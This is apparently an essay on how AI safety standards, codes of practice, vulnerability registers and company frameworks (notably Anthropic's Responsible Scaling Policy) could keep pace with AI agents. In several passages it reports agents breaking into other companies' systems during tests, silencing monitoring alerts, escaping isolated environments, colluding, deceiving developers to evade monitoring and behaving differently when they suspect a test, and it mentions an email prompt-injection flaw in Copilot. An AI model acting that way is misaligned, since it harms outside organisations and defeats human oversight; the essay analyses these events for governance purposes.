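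The behaviour a standard has to control can change much faster. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A committee that had based a test or a limit on Mythos 5 would have had to reconsider it within months. A requirement to put monitoring out of an agent's reach would have applied equally to all three models.

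## Whether consensus bodies can keep pace with AI agents

Researchers who study AI standards broadly agree that formal bodies such as ISO are slow, but disagree about how to fix this. Some would limit these bodies to problems that experts already understand. Others would change how committees work, or give a larger role to the government institutes that test AI models. A more basic doubt is whether anyone can yet write a useful standard for the most capable systems, however fast the committee works.

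### Fifty interviews about AI standards

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), for which two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. People who write standards tend to want more of them. To some, one interviewee said, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". The researchers therefore chose experts with different interests, including people who write standards at formal bodies, people who work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in government or business.

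The researchers focused on standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. Bias in older AI systems is fairly well studied. If a program selects applicants for job interviews, an auditor can compare the shares of men and women it selects. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so an auditor can't judge its fairness from a single comparison like this.

The interviewees thought that international standards could help, but they described several problems. Few companies adopt them, although ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, is an exception. Anthropic announced its certification under that standard in 2025, but its models still entered outside organisations' systems the following year, so a certificate for good management is weak evidence about any particular hazard. Companies also have to choose among overlapping documents from ISO, consortia and government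 institutes. Certification could give them a reason to choose one, but developers change their models so often that a model's certificate might soon lose its value.

Another problem was that fairness depends on values and national law, while standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds. In American practice, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

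Participation was also unequal. Large technology companies pay some people to work on standards full time, while experts from civil society struggle to find five hours a week. A newcomer may need 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Some interviewees said that large companies place experts on several national committees and so can influence several votes, even though each country has only one. But OpenAI and some other leading developers were largely absent.

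Finally, interviewees considered ISO's usual timeline of 18 to 36 months too long for language models. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

### Leaving the newest problems to others

Roberts and Ziosi considered whether faster organisations should replace the formal bodies. This happened with the internet, where ISO tried to write the standards but lost out to newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI safety would go the same way. Companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together, but they have much less reason to agree on rules that protect other people from harm. Formal bodies already have links with governments and certifiers, who can give companies a reason to agree.

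Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend dividing the work. Formal bodies would write higher-level rules for well-established, or "trailing-edge", issues, mostly specifying how a company should manage them. Consortia and government institutes would write the detailed tests for "leading-edge" issues. AI standards need this second layer because methods for testing models change too quickly for ISO, whereas the dimensions and performance requirements in a shipping container standard are enough to build and test a container.

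Robot standards support this division, but also show how it can fail. The general cybersecurity clause in ISO 10218 works because makers can find the detail in IEC 62443. The clause on autonomous decisions in ISO 13482 is just as general, but had no detailed tests to go with it.

### What interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to study how standards bodies work, because outsiders have little other evidence. Many bodies do not publish who proposed or drafted a text, and there is no public record of which companies follow which standards. If people from competing organisations describe the same obstacle, it is probably real.

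Interviews cannot measure how much delay each obstacle causes. Roberts and Ziosi mostly attribute views to "some" or "multiple" interviewees, so readers cannot tell how common each view was. The interviews also cannot show that faster organisations would write better rules, and they took place before the 2026 break-ins. ISO funded the research through a grant. The findings are unflattering to ISO, but the conclusion still includes a role for it.

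The two researchers say their case, which concerns fairness, is not meant to be representative. People disagree about what a fair outcome is, but hardly anyone thinks an agent should break into another company's computers during a test. For hazards of this kind, disagreement about values should be a smaller obstacle than the interviews suggest, while speed may be a larger one.

Other researchers make a similar distinction. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) argues that standards can be used to certify product safety but not respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and need a court's judgement. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* presents a proposal by Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw to divide the work into two tracks. Standards bodies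 would continue to handle product compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety, while the European Commission would handle politically contested subjects and issue common specifications.

Under that proposal, a standards body could require companies to isolate their test environments, but would probably not decide how closely an employer's AI agent may watch staff. Technical questions are not always easy to separate from questions of values. How much pain a cobot may cause is also a question of values, although the standard sets the limit in a table of pressures.

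### Testing standards before they apply

Some researchers would rather change the formal process than work around it. *Towards experimental standardization for AI governance in the EU* (Prifti and Fosch-Villaronga, 2024) proposes testing a standard's effects and effectiveness in advance. It argues that this would give European standards more legitimacy and fill gaps in what standards writers know about AI.

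Such a test might have revealed before publication that the speed formula for cobots allows too high a speed in some postures. A committee could test a clause on AI agents more easily, by asking several companies to run the same tasks with and without the required protection and counting how often an agent silences an alert.

*An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes a project that collected developers' experience with three standards, including ISO 13482, and passed it to the people who write them. Some developers found ISO 13482 easy to follow, while others wanted more concrete examples and measures. Workshop participants also wanted the standard to take account of children, elderly people and pregnant women. The project found that standards bodies admit people who want to take part but do not seek out groups of users.

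*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the same missing connection for AI. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new systems under an authority's supervision, and these trials can show where a standard gives poor guidance. This evidence currently stays in companies' files and trial reports, with no organised route to the committees. The paper recommends common reporting forms, direct contact between sandbox authorities and committees, and comparisons between countries.

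These proposals are sensible and cheap, but companies that volunteer for a sandbox may not be typical. Better evidence also does not shorten the later steps, which delayed the robots' cybersecurity clause most. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that fundamental reform would be very hard and could damage what formal bodies do well. They prefer smaller changes, such as grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, better training, and more use of preliminary drafts like NIST's.

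### A role for government institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes with their own technical staff. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that they help write standards in three groups. The first would consist of the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement from an AI summit in May 2024. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The second would include the United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories. The third and widest is SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, where the institutes would advise their countries' representatives.

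| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are the proposal's own judgements. All three groups could work at the same time, and the signatories could later submit their texts to SC 42 for adoption as international standards. UL's requirements for hoverboards became a consensus standard in a similar way.

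The case for the institutes' expertise has grown stronger since 2024, because the British institute has caught a model taking unauthorised actions on the internet. The institutes don't depend on selling standards, so they could publish theirs for free. However, most would need a broader mandate and more staff. SC 42, meanwhile, grew from 39 participating countries in August 2024 to 49 in September 2025, which makes it more legitimate but probably not faster.

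Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is a poor subject to suggest for SC 42. The proposal itself notes that NIST lists it among the subjects that still need scientific groundwork, and SC 42 is the group with the lowest rating for expertise.

### Does speed favour large companies?

Roberts and Ziosi object that ISO's quicker procedures involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the process. The concern is justified, because a large developer can assign a team to a draft as soon as it appears, while a charity may not hear about it before the vote.

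But a slow procedure offers little protection either. Yeung and Shaw make the same complaint about the ordinary European process, in which well-funded companies can weaken protections for other people. A process that takes years may favour those who can afford to attend every meeting. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that if formal bodies cannot work faster, the practices of large companies will become the de facto standard. It therefore recommends fast-tracking standards for AI agents, provided the drafting is open and users test and update the results.

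Governments can intervene to balance other influences on standards. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, find that the European Commission has taken an unusually active part in working groups on AI standards, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards more generally.

The capture objection also applies to the alternative that Roberts and Ziosi prefer, since by their own account the faster organisations work more closely with the leading AI companies than ISO does. If a company helps to write the detailed tests, a general standard from ISO will not prevent it from choosing easy ones. Government institutes are a safer choice than industry consortia, though they too need access that the companies control. Whether somebody independent can examine a draft and object to it seems more important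 than how quickly it is written.

### Doubts about any standard

Even a faster committee must decide how specific to make its standard. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a committee that writes specific requirements must revise them as quickly as the technology changes, while a standard that refers to "best practices" gives companies and auditors little guidance. The paper still considers a credible standard achievable and calls for insurers to help, since they pay for harm that a weak standard fails to prevent.

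In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) name two obstacles to standardization: AI systems behave stochastically, so the same input can produce different results, and the methods for evaluating them are immature. Faster committees would not remove these obstacles, because a committee cannot standardize a safety test if nobody knows how to design one.

*Position* (2026), which argues for ISO-like standards for AI, reports a further objection that strict rules slow useful innovation and keep out new companies. This is a reason to keep requirements few and clear, but it does not show that standards cannot reduce harm.

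### Robots and agents compared

The robot record is useful for AI only as far as the two technologies are alike. In several respects they are not.

| Property | Industrial robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A few metres around a fixed arm | Any system it can get into over a network |
| Measure of harm | Force and pressure on the body | No common unit |
| Design | Mostly fixed at sale | Changes with each update, tool and instruction |
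| Stopping | Cutting the power usually ends the danger | Ending the program does not undo its actions |
| Behaviour under test | The same as in use, if the conditions match | May depend on whether it takes the situation for a test |
| Time in use | Often more than ten years | Sometimes only months |

A company can limit an agent's reach by restricting its permissions and network access, much as a fence limits access to a robot. Both barriers can have gaps. The safety rail in Michigan was open at its ends, and a configuration mistake gave Anthropic's models internet access during tests. But a gap in a rail is easy to see, and a robot arm does not look for one, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

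Harm from robots is easier to measure than harm from AI agents, though the difference is smaller than it seems. Robot researchers agree on what to measure but still disagree about how much pressure causes pain. An agent can leak data, damage software or give dangerous advice, and no single scale covers all of these. Standards bodies may still be able to set limits for one use at a time. In the sepsis experiment, for example, the researchers could count missed patients and add up costs.

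Like AI systems, robots change after sale, since factories fit new grippers and install new software. The problem is larger with AI because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, some relevant properties may appear only after deployment, when real users interact with the system. A test before release cannot cover all of them.

Cutting a robot's power is not always safe, since a humanoid may fall over. An AI agent can usually be stopped, but stopping it may come too late. After Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, switching off the model would not have removed that software from the systems that had installed it. When hundreds of agents work together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, an operator also has to find and stop every one.

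The most serious difference between robots and AI agents is how they behave under test. A robot arm presses on a measuring device just as it would press on a hand in the same position. An AI model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes its surroundings are real. Mythos 5 carried on with its attack partly because it mistook a real network for a simulation. It would be worse for a standard if a model recognised a test and behaved more carefully than usual, because even 3,000 trials without a mistake would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in a customer's network.

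Anthropic has recently released a new model about every seven weeks, less time than ISO needs to complete an eight-week vote on a publicly available specification.

Testers can repeat trials more quickly and cheaply with agents than with robots, whereas every measurement in the Mainz pain study needed a volunteer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. That is roughly 6,100 a day over seven weeks, which is feasible for many short tasks because computers can run them in parallel. Running enough trials is therefore less of an obstacle than making them realistic enough to predict how the agent behaves in use.

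### What carries over from robots

The duty to assess hazards not listed in any standard carries over best, because it does not depend on how quickly a committee works. The EU's AI Act already includes a version of this duty for high-risk systems. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's required risk management system as a backbone for its other requirements, since providers use it to decide, for example, how much human oversight is effective for their product. Agents change often, so companies would have to repeat the assessment whenever they adopt a new model, connect a new tool or widen an agent's permissions.

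Interim texts give companies something to follow while a committee works, as the German insurers' provisional limits for cobots did for factories. A short document on isolating test environments and protecting monitoring could apply to many models, so an eight-week vote would be acceptable. ISO lets such a document stand for six years, which would be too long without a review.

Standards for AI agents, like those for robots, also need measurements before limits. Later tests cast doubt on some of the estimated contact limits for cobots, and a limit on how often an agent may take a harmful action would be no better founded today, because the rate can change sharply from one model to the next. The safety thresholds proposed for the Seoul signatories would need agreed tests first. Requirements on what an agent can access do not have to wait for those tests, just as factories could fence off robots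 long before anyone had measured how hard a robot can safely press on a hand.

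## Codes, company frameworks and registers that change without a ballot

Many of the written rules that frontier AI developers follow never went through a standards ballot. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for the European Commission, and developers write their own frameworks. Security specialists keep public registers of software flaws and attack methods, and can add some entries within days. Most of these documents can change faster than an ISO standard, but the people who can add a requirement can often remove it just as easily.

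### The EU code of practice

The code is a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act calls the risks from these models systemic because they could affect the whole EU market. The drafting chairs say in *AI Act Documents* that the Commission appointed them from industry, universities and policymaking, and that they finished the safety chapter in nine months.

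Companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on three drafts but had no vote. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added provisions in response to comments on the first. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs left out performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final code. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and member states then had to assess whether it was adequate, as AI Data & Analytics Network explains.

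Developers that sign the code must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, but the final list has no separate entries for them.

Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, explains that signatories do this for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They compile possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. An appendix lists possible sources of these risks, including models that collude with one another. The code mentioned collusion a year before the public learned of the agents' message board, but it did not prescribe any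 particular protection against collusion.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) can also become stricter without a revision, because appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, much as ISO 12100 expects of machine designers. But the chapter applies only to model providers, so a company that builds a system from somebody else's model, such as a team of agents, has no duties under it.

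The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage a review of the code where appropriate, especially as new standards emerge, but it sets no deadline. Until the AI Office starts a revision, a new hazard enters the process only if a developer finds it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that, if widely adopted, would go far beyond what the industry was doing. A company can object by refusing to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must then show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

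### From an incident report to a rule

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify on that ground. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception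 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Neither system automatically turns a report into a requirement. In California, the emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and lawmakers may or may not act on them. The EU code is more direct, because a serious incident can oblige the developer to reassess its own safety framework, but the developer still decides what to change.

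### Registers of flaws and attacks

An entry in a register can become binding, as happens with the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list of software flaws. MITRE, an American research organisation, has run the list since 1999 with federal money. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker or to another of the several hundred organisations that may assign CVE numbers. The recipient checks the report, gives the flaw a number and publishes a short description. A maker that disagrees can have the entry marked as disputed.

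A CVE entry alone does not require anyone to fix the flaw. But CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a second list of flaws that attackers are already using. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy to be added. Under a directive CISA issued in 2021, federal agencies then had to fix the flaw by a deadline, normally two weeks for recent flaws.

A flaw can therefore go from discovery to a binding deadline within weeks, while the cybersecurity clause in ISO 10218 took almost eight years. But a CVE entry deals with one known weakness, whereas the clause requires robot makers to look for weaknesses in every new design. Private factories also have no duty to follow CISA's deadlines.

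Some flaws in AI products fit the CVE list well because they have a specific product, a maker and a repair. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published an entry for a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could have tricked Copilot into leaking private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. An agent's tendency to read ordinary instructions too broadly is harder to list, because engineers can't point to a faulty piece of code and the next model may behave differently.

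MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes methods of attacking AI systems and illustrates them with real cases and demonstrations. Outsiders can submit material, and MITRE decides what to include. MITRE developed 14 techniques that concern agents with the security company Zenity and added them in October 2025. But ATLAS is mainly about people who attack AI systems, so it is less useful for agents that break into other systems with no attacker involved.

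OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, came closer to anticipating the incidents of 2026. Its volunteers wrote and published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The list includes insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, and "rogue agents". It gives advice on each danger but sets no limits that an inspector could measure.

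Neither ATLAS nor the OWASP list obliges anyone to act. A buyer can write them into a contract, or another standard can refer to them, as the payment card industry's security standard has done with OWASP's older advice on web applications. Otherwise, developers are free to ignore listed hazards such as rogue agents.

### What company frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The EU code requires signatories to have one, but several developers had published theirs before the code existed.

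*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established standards on risk. It found that the standards describe how to search for risks without listing any, while the frameworks mostly list risks and contain little on how to search for more. Meta's framework came closest to describing a search, with threat scenarios and workshops with outside experts.

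A developer's criteria can also keep a new hazard off its list. OpenAI lists a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Its 2025 framework defined "severe" as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that breaks into one company to learn how a test is scored causes far less harm than that, so OpenAI could leave such break-ins off its list without violating its own rules.

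The thresholds in the frameworks are also hard to compare. Aviation authorities limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI developers, by contrast, usually describe a dangerous capability in words. Ziosi and colleagues found that they rarely explain how likely or severe the resulting harm would be, so two companies may both call a risk "high" and mean very different things.

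In other respects the frameworks are ahead of the standards. Some developers use a quick test to decide when a model needs a thorough one, and some have channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly require. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers combine these features with the more systematic methods in the standards and set clear criteria for when to update a framework. Their comparison relies largely on published documents, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

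### Nine versions of one framework

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and its record of changes is unusually complete. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers nine versions in less than three years.

| Version | Added or clarified | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Six months between full tests instead of three; no fixed safety margin |
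| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public risk reports and safety roadmaps | No unconditional promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research | |
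| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can demand an outside review | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Not clear from the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Fewer employees must receive the full report |

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the directors. Outsiders have no formal say but can influence the policy. Readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0, and Anthropic published a clarification 37 days later.

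Anthropic added the threshold for AI research before any known incident, because it feared that rapid progress could outpace its ability to assess new dangers. The current version also has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The changelog records no later addition, so this threshold apparently dates from the February 2026 rewrite, before the summer's disclosures. But it concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely, so a model that breaks into a few companies during a test would normally fall below it.

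The most recent version took effect on 8 July 2026, 13 days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December. By then the company had responded to the incidents in other ways, including changes to its tests and monitoring, but it had not added reckless break-ins to the framework, even though it could have revised the document in weeks.

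Some of the rules were loosened for practical reasons. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but Anthropic should expect suspicion for doubling a limit it had missed.

The timing of version 2.2 was worse. In that version, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security level, ASL-3, had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the more likely danger. Outsiders had almost no time to examine that argument before the release.

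Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 changed that central promise and separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

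*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, describes one of the original goals as forcing developers to work urgently on safeguards. A company that cannot release a model until its security is good enough has a strong reason to improve security. The new roadmaps are supposed to preserve some of that pressure, but their goals are not firm commitments.

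*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports and roadmaps for their transparency, though both rely largely on Anthropic's own account. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, and the second is a reason to care about one company's framework even if its models turn out to be safe.

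### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The terms were harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

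Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people workspace and equipment and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

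On 5 November, METR published the first results of its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

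METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers cannot check much of the basis for those conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier pilot at four companies, noted no important redactions beyond those it described. The later assessment's subject may explain the difference, since a company's research methods are among its most valuable secrets.

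A second review dealt with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

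Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this declaration on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already said in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

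The declaration may oblige Anthropic to obtain a full outside review. Its policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that the company has judged to be past the threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because the November decision rests partly on future models. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is past the threshold, and it had already changed the definition in April and July.

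In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude relatives, partners and housemates of its staff, but not friends.

The criticism about authority is correct. A bank supervisor works for a government that can impose penalties, while METR can only publish. Publication still has some value, because without METR, outsiders would not know that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one.

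Reuters reported that OpenAI accepted the principle within days of Amodei's promise and said assessors should have "editorial independence". But some experts warned that without agreed standards and laws for such reviews, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

### Adding a rule and removing one

The table compares what it takes to add something with what it takes to remove it.

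| Mechanism | Adding | Removing | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | New drafting, which took nine months the first time | New drafting | Participants through comments; the Commission and member states in judging adequacy |
| Company framework | Board approval, sometimes within weeks | Board approval, sometimes within weeks | Staff, reviewers and the public, without a veto |
| CVE list | One authorised organisation, often within days | A rejected entry keeps its number and a note | The maker or the finder |
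| ATLAS and OWASP lists | MITRE's staff or OWASP's volunteers, in a new version | A new version | Anyone, through comments |
| Embedded assessors | They can recommend a rule but not impose one | The developer can end their access, subject to its contract | The assessors, by publishing what they are allowed to |

Speed is most valuable when a developer has just discovered a danger. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. No standards body could have acted so quickly. But the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it on its own.

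Existing laws mainly make such reversals visible. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must keep a changelog and give the AI Office access to the full framework. Outsiders can then criticise a developer for weakening a rule, but in California they may learn of the change only after it has taken effect.

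A better arrangement would let a developer add a protection at once, but require it to announce a removal some months in advance and publish an outside reviewer's opinion first. The delay would sometimes keep a useless rule in force, such as a test that no longer measures anything, so the reviewer would need the power to shorten the delay. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could not have dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard eight days before the standard first applied to a model.
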